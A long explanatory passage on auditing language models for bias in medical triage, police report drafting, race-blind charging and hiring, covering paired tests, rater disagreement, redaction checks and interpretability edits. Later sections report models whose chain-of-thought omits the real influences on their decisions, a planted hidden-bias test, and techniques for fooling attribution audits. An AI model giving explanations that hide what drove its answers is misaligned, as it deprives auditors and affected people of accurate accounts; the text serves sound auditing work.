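Another option is to ask physicians. Gourabathina and colleagues had ten physicians decide whether patients should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or referral. Three physicians judged each case, and the majority's answer on the original version became the standard. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could notice that only the gender or tone had changed.

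The physicians often disagreed. Their answers matched the majority 85.4 percent of the time on home care and 94.0 percent on visits. With three votes per case, this implies that one physician dissented in about 44 percent of home-care decisions and 18 percent of visit decisions. When a model's answer differs from a 2–1 majority, it may just be the answer the third physician gave.

To separate bias from justified changes, the researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority gave the same answer to both versions. Averaged over changes in gender and tone, accuracy on these cases fell by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' own accuracy changed little, partly because the researchers had selected cases where the physicians' majority answer was stable.

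The study gives stronger evidence that GPT-4o's answers are unstable than that they are biased by gender. Across all cases, the model's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit fell from 96.4 to 89.6 percent when the researchers swapped the patient's gender, and to 88.1 percent when they removed it. Because removing gender lowered accuracy at least as much as swapping it, the rewording itself may have caused some of the drop. The drop also doesn't show whether women or men received worse advice.

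Physicians can bring their own biases to such a panel. Young and Matthews cite a study of white medical trainees, half of whom believed false claims about how Black and white people's bodies differ. An auditor can reduce this risk by hiding identity from the panel when it should not matter, and by asking the panel to justify any difference when it should.

### Grading written advice

Many medical products write explanations or summaries, and these can be biased even when the recommendation is the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds assumptions about whether a patient will take their medicine or how they perceive pain. A doctor who reads these assumptions may ask different questions or describe the patient differently in the notes.

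Because there is no single answer to score, auditors usually ask people to grade the text. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed a widely cited method at Google. Their collection, EquityMedQA, contains 4,619 examples in seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. Raters look for six problems:

- inaccurate information for some groups
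- exclusion of some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- failure to mention social causes of unequal health
- failure to correct a biased question
- the potential to withhold information or care from some groups

Raters can grade one answer alone, compare two answers to the same question, or compare answers to two questions that differ only in the patient's identity or circumstances. The last format suits the pregnancy and fracture cases because raters can consider whether the change in advice makes sense. An auditor should ask raters whether the advice should differ before showing them the model's answers, so that a fluent explanation doesn't persuade them that a difference was justified.

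Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model. Specialists in health equity, who study unfair differences in health between groups, found bias in 12.6 percent of its answers to the harder EquityMedQA questions and in 3.0 percent of its answers to a set of ordinary health questions. The 12.6 percent figure is not an estimate of how often real patients would receive biased advice.

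The result also depended on who did the grading. On a shared set of 240 questions, physicians found bias in 7.8 percent of answers and equity specialists in 22.0 percent. Even if the specialists flagged every answer that the physicians did, a typical physician and specialist would disagree about at least 14.2 percent of answers. Auditors often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

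kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who flag 7.8 and 22.0 percent of answers at random would agree 73.6 percent of the time, mostly because both would call most answers unbiased. At those rates, two raters can agree on at most 85.8 percent of answers, so kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, could be at most (0.858 − 0.736) ÷ (1 − 0.736), or about 0.46. On the EquityMedQA questions, the physicians flagged slightly more answers than the specialists did, so they were not simply more lenient.

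Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide this disagreement. A hospital would learn more from each group's separate rates, along with the answers the raters disagreed about and their reasons. It could then correct factual errors immediately and ask patients from the affected group about disputed phrases.

### What a hospital can monitor

A test before purchase covers only the configuration tested. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 through an online service instead of on their own computer, it recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often on the clinician-written cases. The model was the same, but its numerical precision, software and prompt format differed. Across models, the share of high-dose recommendations for the same white male patients ranged from 6 to 93 percent. A hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of paired cases, including some where the advice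 should change, and rerun it after every update.

Hospitals can also compare advice with what happened to real patients. For triage, one useful measure is

undertriage rate = patients rated non-urgent who needed intensive care within a day ÷ all patients who needed intensive care within a day

The hospital would calculate this separately for each group and also track unnecessary urgent ratings. Few patients need intensive care, so a small hospital may have to combine several years of data or share data with others. The hospital will also miss patients who went home and deteriorated elsewhere. Staff who see the model's advice may change the outcome by following or overriding it, so the cleanest data come from a trial period in which the model runs but nobody sees its ratings.

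Paired tests on recent cases can reveal problems sooner. Suppose a hospital reruns 1,000 cases with the patient's sex changed, and the model changes its rating in 10 percent of them. Clinicians can then sort those 100 cases into warranted differences, unwarranted differences and noise. Rerunning the original cases unchanged would identify much of the noise. The clinicians should also review some cases where the rating stayed the same, to find any where the model should have treated the patients differently, such as by recommending a pregnancy test.

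Warning the model about bias or hiding the patient's identity may help, but neither is a complete solution. In the study by Omar and colleagues, prompting reduced bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7 percent of pairs, and removing name, age and gender cut that to 0.5 percent with little loss of agreement with the hospital's own triage ratings. But hiding the sex or age of the 28-year-old with abdominal pain gives the model less reason to suggest a pregnancy test.

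## Auditing language models in policing and the courts

A suspect's race should have no bearing on whether a prosecutor brings charges. California therefore requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing it, and many of them use a language model to remove it from police reports. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe bc2, a redaction program they developed, in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. In early 2025, 29 of the state's 58 counties reported using bc2, and prosecutors applied it to at least 119,030 cases that year.

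Police also use language models to draft reports. The best-known product, Draft One, is made by Axon, the company that makes Tasers, and drafts reports from body-camera audio. An investigation by the digital-rights group EFF (2025) found that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, produced more than 3,000 reports with it between December 2024 and March 2025. Adoption is uneven. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*), while police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial (Techdirt, 2025, *Anchorage Police Department*).

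Lawyers use language models to search case law and summarise files. The best-documented risk in this work is invented cases and citations. Published tests have rarely compared results between groups of defendants.

Risk assessment still relies mostly on older statistical tools such as COMPAS. Researchers have asked language models for verdicts and sentences, but in hypothetical cases.

### Dialect as a cue

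Police reports and transcripts contain people's own words, which can suggest a speaker's race even when nobody states it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how 12 models react to African American English. *Nature* published the study later that year.

The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. They put both versions into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent":

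association = average of log(probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard text)

A positive value means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2 percent after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.1 percent after the other version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

In the criminal cases, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. The models convicted 66 more of every 1,000 defendants who used African American English than of those who used standard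 English, but the four-fifths rule would not flag this gap. The acquittal rates were 31.3 and 37.9 percent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.83, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

A test that stated the defendant's race could also have missed the problem. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When dialect was the only cue, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud".

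The researchers call these overt and covert stereotypes, and they suspect that training on human feedback widens the gap between them. They compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert stereotypes rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about a training method, but the result fits the idea that developers correct the prejudice they test for.

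The conviction rates don't estimate courtroom outcomes, because courts don't decide cases on a single tweet. They also combine results from the translated pairs with results from a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match, so differences in subject matter may account for part of the gap.

### What newer models do

Language models still reacted to dialect in tests from 2026. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English significantly lower for professional tone and for how educated the writer seemed. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so. The pattern was weaker for intelligence, where 16 models gave lower ratings and 11 of the differences were significant.

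The test format affects results here, as it does in hiring. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reused the translated tweets and found more bias when models saw both versions together. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring tests, by contrast, models that saw identical applications under different names ranked them equally. Developers may have trained models to treat names, but not dialects, even-handedly, though nobody has compared the two cues in the same experiment.

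*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still wrote stereotyped content about African Americans, but in a very positive tone. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but almost none when the instructions were in African American English. Answers to the dialect prompts were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion. The dialect prompt began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have been responding partly to its exaggeratedly casual style.

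The bias also extends beyond American dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in a test of housing decisions. They found that ten models responded to both a dialect's racial associations and its prestige.

An auditor therefore has to test dialect separately from names and stated race. But ratings of tone or suitability as a tenant can't show whether the gap in convictions has grown or shrunk since GPT-4.

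### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a court used a language model to assess risk, an auditor would want to compare its predictions with later crimes. As with COMPAS, the auditor would have to use arrests instead, because those are what court records contain. Heavier patrols in one neighbourhood can therefore make its residents look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

Even arrest data are incomplete, because they don't show whether people held in jail would have been arrested again if released. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and is equally accurate for both. In each group, it rates 400 people as higher risk, of whom 200 would not be arrested again if released, and 600 as low risk, of whom 480 would not be. Judges release everyone rated low risk. They also release half of the people rated higher risk in group A but only a tenth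 of those in group B, chosen at random in both groups.

| People who would not be arrested again | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 200 | 200 |
| Higher risk and released | 100 | 20 |
| Low risk, all released | 480 | 480 |
| True false positive rate | 200 of 680 (29%) | 200 of 680 (29%) |
| Rate among people released | 100 of 580 (17%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

The tool wrongly flags people in both groups equally often, but an auditor who studies only the people released would conclude that it wrongly flags group A about four times as often as group B. The harm falls mainly on group B, because 180 people in that group are in jail who would not have been arrested again if released. The audit misses these errors because its data exclude people who were detained.

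The auditor can instead report a range for each group's false positive rate. The court detained 360 higher-risk people in group B. If all of them would have been arrested again after release, the rate is 4 percent. If none would, it is 380 of 860, or 44 percent. The same calculation for group A gives 17 to 38 percent. The ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell from these data which group the tool treats worse.

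Releasing a random sample of higher-risk defendants would narrow the ranges, but few courts would agree to it. Where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, researchers can instead compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some people that a strict judge would have detained. Researchers still learn nothing from this about defendants whom every judge detains.

### Why a drafted report resists scoring

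A police report has no later outcome that could prove it right or wrong. Bias may lie in its wording, its framing or what it leaves out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asks whether software that drafts reports will record agreement, or even a confession, when a man says "yeah" just to show that he is listening. If he doesn't respond to a question, "did not answer" and "refused to answer" both fit the transcript, but a prosecutor will read them differently.

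Omissions are harder to notice. Draft One works from a transcript, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) warns that a draft cannot include information that nobody spoke aloud, unless the officer adds it. Axon advises officers to narrate events as they happen and to repeat what people tell them. This makes the record fuller, but it also makes the officer's account more likely to reach the draft than that of someone who is frightened or far from the microphone. The software supports only English, so if a witness speaks another language, the draft depends on the officer's spoken translation. Speech recognition also makes more errors with speakers of African American English, which could distort the transcript before the language model uses it.

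The vendor may have its own interest in how a police report frames events. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company could train its software to omit its other products or present them favourably. Axon, for instance, would benefit if reports described Taser use in a flattering way. Stanley's argument is about incentives and is not evidence that Axon has done this.

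An auditor can score a draft more easily by listing the facts of the incident and checking which ones the draft includes. Actors could stage the same traffic stop twice, with the driver speaking African American English in one recording and standard English in the other. Suppose each recording contains ten facts that help the driver. If, over repeated runs, the drafts include eight of those facts for one recording and five for the other, the tool treats the two drivers differently. Readers who do not know the purpose of the test could then grade the wording of the drafts.

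### Saved drafts and the laws that require them

In a real case, an auditor needs the recording, the first draft and the signed report. If a fact is on the recording but missing from the first draft, the software left it out, and Axon can investigate. If the fact is in the first draft but missing from the signed report, the officer removed it and should explain why. Without the first draft, Axon and the officer can each blame the other for the omission.

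In 2025, Axon's report-writing software, Draft One, did not keep first drafts. "We don't store the original draft and that's by design", an Axon product manager quoted by EFF said at a roundtable, explaining that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list which reports officers had written with the software, although Axon tracked this internally.

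Another Axon employee defended the policy by pointing out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while Draft One adds a second. EFF's argument is stronger, because the reason to keep the draft is to find out whether the officer or the software made a mistake.

California now requires police to keep the first drafts of reports written with AI. Senate Bill 524 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, as the law firm page AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains. Police must disclose the use of AI at the bottom of every page, according to the radio station KVPR (2025). The legislation tracker ETO AGORA adds that an officer must sign to verify the report's accuracy, and that the agency must keep the first draft for as long as the official report,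 along with a record of who used AI and which footage the AI used.

Utah legislated earlier, with a bill that, as EFF described it, makes police disclose that they used AI. Disclosure alerts a defence lawyer that the software may have made an error, but without the software's draft the lawyer still cannot tell which sentences it wrote.

EFF had argued that Draft One could not comply with the California bill. Axon appears to have changed the product since, because its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing features. But a saved draft may still not show who wrote what. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines a first draft as one "produced solely by AI", but officers can type or dictate details before the software writes anything. Axon records that an officer gave input but does not store the input itself. If an officer typed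 that a suspect had clenched his fists, the claim would appear in the first draft and look as if it came from the software.

Police agencies can also set Draft One to require a minimum amount of editing, or to insert obvious errors that officers must remove before submitting a report. These settings help catch officers who don't read the draft, but an officer can meet the editing minimum by rewording harmless sentences.

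The content of the edits would be more informative. Another Axon document describes a feature that learns an agency's preferred style by comparing its drafts with its final reports. An auditor could use the same comparison to check whether officers correct drafts less often when the suspect belongs to a particular group.

Prosecutors can impose their own conditions. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept police narratives written with AI assistance. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona has warned police about disclosing AI use in narratives.

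### Race-blind charging

California's race-blind charging law, passed in 2022, requires a prosecutor to make an initial charging decision from a narrative without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. The prosecutor then reads the full file and makes the final decision. If the decision changes, the prosecutor must record the change and the reason. According to the Legislature's summary, a defendant can generally request these records after the case ends, and prosecutors may exclude some crimes from this process, including homicides and hate crimes.

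To redact a report, bc2 first converts it to text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then finds the narrative and replaces identifying details with labels such as "Victim 3". The program also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, which the law does not require.

Walia and colleagues first checked whether bc2 removes what it should. They had a newer model, GPT-5.5, search 1,067 redacted narratives for leaks, and corrected its results using a sample that people had labelled. Information that the law requires prosecutors to hide remained in 3.3 percent of narratives, compared with 98.2 percent before redaction. When they also counted the extra details that bc2 targets, the failure rate was 6.7 percent, down from 30.0 percent for the first version, which often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers measured this improvement on the same narratives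 they had used to improve the program, so its failure rate on new reports may be higher.

Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7 percent of reports. The researchers' sample favoured long narratives with many identifying details, which could explain some of the difference. Prosecutors may also overlook leaks or not bother to report them.

The second test checked whether the redactions hide race. Walia and colleagues used another language model to rate clues in 1,445 narratives, then trained statistical models to predict from those clues whether the arrested person was white. They measured the models' success with a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a non-white arrestee as more likely to be non-white than a white arrestee from the same county. Guessing gives 0.5.

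| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| After the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| After bc2's redactions | 0.627 |
| Basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 0.529 |

A prosecutor has to know the basic facts, so the researchers treat 0.529 as the lowest achievable value:

share of remaining signal removed = (0.702 − 0.627) ÷ (0.702 − 0.529) ≈ 43 percent

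Even so, about a third of the avoidable signal in a full narrative remains after bc2 redacts it. In calculating these figures, the researchers also assumed perfect redaction, because they deleted whole categories of clues from their model instead of testing it on bc2's actual output. Experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at guessing than the model. bc2 also leaves quotations in African American English unchanged. This is reasonable, since prosecutors need to know what a witness actually said, but it preserves the cue that Hofmann and colleagues showed can trigger prejudice.

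Hiding race helps only if race was affecting decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) tested an older redaction program in a large district attorney's office, where charging decisions had shown little sign of racial bias. Prosecutors charged 57 percent of the cases they had first reviewed blind and 52 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with blind review as without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The pilot found no clear effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one in either direction.

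In the pilot, prosecutors reversed their initial blind decision in 144 of 416 cases, or 35 percent, after seeing the full file. In most of these reversals, they decided not to charge the suspect. If prosecutors gave white suspects the benefit of the doubt more often at this stage, the bias would return. An auditor could look for it by comparing reversals, and the reasons recorded for them, by race.

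A larger randomised trial should give a better answer. Its funder, Arnold Ventures, describes a plan to involve up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had recently completed a trial of race-blind charging, but gave no results.

Redaction can't repair a biased report. If an officer or a drafting tool leaves out that somebody else threw the first punch, the redacted version will leave it out too. Law360 reports a further concern that race-blind charging could hinder reforms that depend on recognising racial disparities. Prosecutors' offices can avoid this by hiding race from the person making the first decision while keeping it in their records, so that an auditor can still compare charging rates between groups.

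## Explaining why a model treated one person as it did

Comparing charging or selection rates can show that one group fares worse than another, but it does not explain why a model treated a particular applicant, patient or defendant as it did. An investigator looking for the reason can change details in the person's file and run the model again, read the explanation the model wrote, or examine the calculations inside the model.

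### Changing the file and running it again

Employers use applicant tracking systems to collect and screen applications. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a method for auditing these systems one decision at a time, called the AI Bias Firewall (AIBF). The auditor first sorts the system's inputs into qualifications, such as education, and "protected proxies", meaning sex, race, age over forty and anything closely tied to them. The system scores the application as submitted. The auditor then resets the proxies to the values of the more favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone, and has the system score the application again:

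shift = original score − score with the proxies reset

A negative shift means the proxies lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, AIBF flags the decision for a person to review.

Barach tried this on a standard set of US census records. As a stand-in for hiring software, Barach trained a simple statistical model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model gave one applicant, a non-white woman over forty, a score of 28.1 and rejected her. With the proxies reset, she scored 66.3, enough to advance.

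AIBF also attributed 9.8 points of her loss to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5 points, but her score moved by 38.1, probably because AIBF measures the total shift on the audited model itself and estimates each characteristic's share with a simpler linear approximation. The applicant could rely on the finding that the three characteristics together changed the decision, but not on the points assigned to each.

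Resetting the proxies changed 8.0 percent of decisions in the census test, mostly from acceptance to rejection. Only 0.9 percent changed from rejection to acceptance. Barach reports that the size of the shift identifies the changed decisions with an AUC of 0.963, where guessing would give 0.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two scores used to calculate the shift already show exactly which decisions changed.

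The second test used ProPublica's COMPAS data, but again on a model that Barach trained, so it did not audit the commercial COMPAS tool. Resetting race changed the risk label from unfavourable to favourable for 2.65 percent of the 1,584 defendants, or about 42 people. Correcting all flagged decisions raised the impact ratio only from 0.645 to 0.703. Most of the disparity therefore came through inputs that Barach classed as legitimate, such as age and the number of prior offences.

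Barach calls this proxy leakage. But a longer record can reflect more past offending, heavier policing or both, and rerunning the file can't show which. If the auditor had listed prior offences as a proxy, the audit would probably have flagged many more of the same model's decisions. Anyone who disputes an AIBF result should therefore first examine which inputs the auditor classed as proxies.

Barach also states that the method is model-based and not causal. It measures how the software's output changes when its inputs are altered, not how the person's life would have differed had they belonged to another group. Suppose a woman took three years off work to care for a child, and the software penalizes gaps in employment. Resetting her sex leaves the gap in place, so AIBF would show no shift. Whether the penalty is fair depends on the job and on who takes such breaks.

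### Applying the test to a language model

A language model reads a résumé as running text, which makes the proxies harder to list. In résumés without names, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) signals a Tamil woman through the Tamil language, Indian dance and volunteering at a temple, and a white man through rugby and ice hockey. An auditor who changes only the name would miss these signals. Changing all the signals at once could also change what the résumé conveys about leadership or experience.

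Language models can also give different answers to the same input from run to run. If a model advances an applicant 60 percent of the time, two runs on the same file will disagree 48 percent of the time. A single answer that changes when the applicant's identity is changed is therefore weak evidence that identity made the difference. Yet Young and Matthews note that researchers rarely compare how often answers change when identity is changed with how often they change when the input stays the same.

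To explain one person's result, an auditor could run the applicant's original file 100 times and a copy with only the name changed another 100 times. If the model advances the original 40 times and the copy 60 times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.8). The auditor can then tell the applicant that her name cut her chance of advancing from about 60 to 40 percent. But the employer probably ran her file only once, and the copy also failed 40 times, so the auditor can't tell her that her name caused her rejection.

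### Feature attribution and how to game it

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and a baseline value. More complicated models need an approximation, such as LIME or SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP averages how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

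An input can have a large attribution without changing the decision. Suppose the cutoff is 50. Sex accounts for most of the attribution for an applicant who scores 10, but removing its effect would raise her score only to 18. For another applicant, sex accounts for a small part of the attribution, but removing its effect would raise her score from 48 to 51. Only the second applicant was rejected because of her sex. An earlier version of AIBF ranked decisions by the protected features' share of the total attribution. On the census data, that ranking had an AUC of 0.265 for finding changed decisions, which is worse than random guessing (0.5).

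A dishonest developer can also manipulate attributions. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP generate. The copies often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them. The resulting explanations attributed the models' decisions to harmless features.

Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a different trick, which they called fairwashing. They searched for simple sets of rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked fairer. A company could present such rules as the explanation for its model's decisions.

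These older results did not involve language models, but they still matter for explanations that a vendor supplies. If a vendor attributes a rejection to lack of experience, an auditor can add experience to the file and see whether the decision changes. The altered files should resemble real applications, and the vendor should not know which ones are part of the audit.

### Explanations that models write

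A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can misrepresent why it gave that answer, even though it reads like a direct account. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this. In one experiment, they rearranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

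Turpin and colleagues found that explanations could also hide social bias. In an example inspired by that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman with somewhat different strengths. In 100 runs, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

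Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. For each fact in a question, they measured how much the model's answers changed when they altered or removed it, and how often the model's explanations mentioned it. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly mention the facts that affected the answers.

One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose. Wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but GPT-4o never mentioned wealth when explaining them and always cited the two men's tasks, which had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man asking for help. Training to avoid stereotypes was probably the hidden influence,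 and it would have protected the low-income man.

The average scores on 30 such questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The samples were small, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. The ranking is also a poor guide to harm, because GPT-3.5 had the highest score but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. One question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, so a clinician who checked them would have been checking the wrong evidence.

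Explanations from newer models trained to reason at length don't reliably include what influenced their answers either. Barez and colleagues cite a test that put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned using that answer about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues also cite a caution that such tests can overstate the problem, because an explanation can leave out some influences and still describe others correctly.

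### Sixty-three changed decisions and no mention of race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models' output reveals when an applicant's demographics influence their hiring recommendations. They used real information technology résumés, changed only the names and pronouns, and told the models not to discriminate. With a brief prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black and white applicants for interview at nearly the same rate.

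The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page. Black applicants' interview rates were now 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher than white applicants', averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions. Women also had an advantage, but usually a smaller one. Removing the careers page's language about diversity made little difference.

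In a test that used an older Claude model, asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap to 3.9 points or less. But when the researchers also told the models to accept only about the top 10 percent of candidates, the gap rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. An auditor who tested the brief prompt would have missed the disparity in all of these models.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender as a factor. In one pair, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same military career and engineering degree. It described Williams's skills as transferable but treated Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies as a reason to doubt that he belonged in the top tier.

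Some of the 63 changes may have been random, in which case there was no demographic influence to disclose in the reasoning. But randomness is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because interview rates in that scenario were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for undisclosed influences on a model's decisions. A language model reads a few sample applications and proposes details that might affect the decisions. For each detail, it writes one version of an application that emphasises the detail and another that removes it. The program reports the detail if it shifts the audited model's decisions significantly in one direction and the audited model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

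The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had an undisclosed preference for women, and five had an undisclosed preference for applicants with Black-associated names or affiliations. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. The program also found influences that a conventional audit might not have looked for, including formal writing in loan applications and, for one model, Spanish fluency in hiring.

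These models were mostly from 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in five newer models, but they used invented profiles and did not add company descriptions. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found an effect in a different task. Doctors whose names suggested they were women, Hispanic, South Asian or Black gained one to three percentage points over doctors with white men's names, but the models' stated reasons never mentioned this.

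### What a disclosed reason is worth

In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race far more often than the other models. For one concept, it did so in 67.5 percent of its initial answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study's program counts a denial like this as disclosure, so it would not report an influence that Grok routinely denied. A reader should also test the denial by changing the demographic detail and rerunning the application.

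Arcuschin and colleagues checked their program by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise particular details without revealing this in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 planted biases. However, it can only test details that the first language model proposes. The researchers also treat each result as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination. A preference for clear English, for example, might be justified when hiring an editor but not a warehouse worker.

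Written reasoning is still useful to an auditor. If a model writes that it rejected someone because of race, that is a strong lead, though the auditor learns little about whether race mattered if the reasoning never mentions it. An auditor can also test the other reasons a model gives. For example, Claude criticised the format of Baker's résumé, so an auditor could improve the format and see whether Claude then accepted him. Claude made a similar criticism of Williams's résumé but accepted her, which suggests that the format was not decisive.

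### Editing race and gender inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that encodes a concept, such as a person's race. Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender by changing these patterns directly.

They first ran a set of invented scenarios about Black and white people through each model. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, after some rescaling, is a direction that separates the two groups. They also calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint:

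edited activations = activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose white applicants average 4 along the direction and Black applicants average 2. The edit moves a résumé to the midpoint, 3, whether it started at 2.3 or 3.8, and changes nothing outside that direction. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits at every layer.

The edit requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so Karvonen and Marks used four models with downloadable weights. The table gives average interview rates for résumés accompanied by Meta's company description.

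| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

The racial gaps nearly disappeared after the edit. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 percent, but that figure is an average over the four anti-discrimination instructions. With one of those instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

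The edit also changed overall recommendation rates. Gemma-3 12B recommended about 67 percent of both groups afterwards, a higher rate than either group had before. Mistral's gap closed because Black applicants' rate fell by almost 13 points. An employer could adjust the cutoff to restore the number of interviews. But if an auditor reran one rejected applicant's file through the edited Gemma-3 12B and the decision changed, the auditor could not attribute the change to race alone, because the edit raised the model's recommendation rate for both groups. Gemma-3 12B also lost 3.7 points on a broad test of knowledge, while the other three models lost 1.1 or less.

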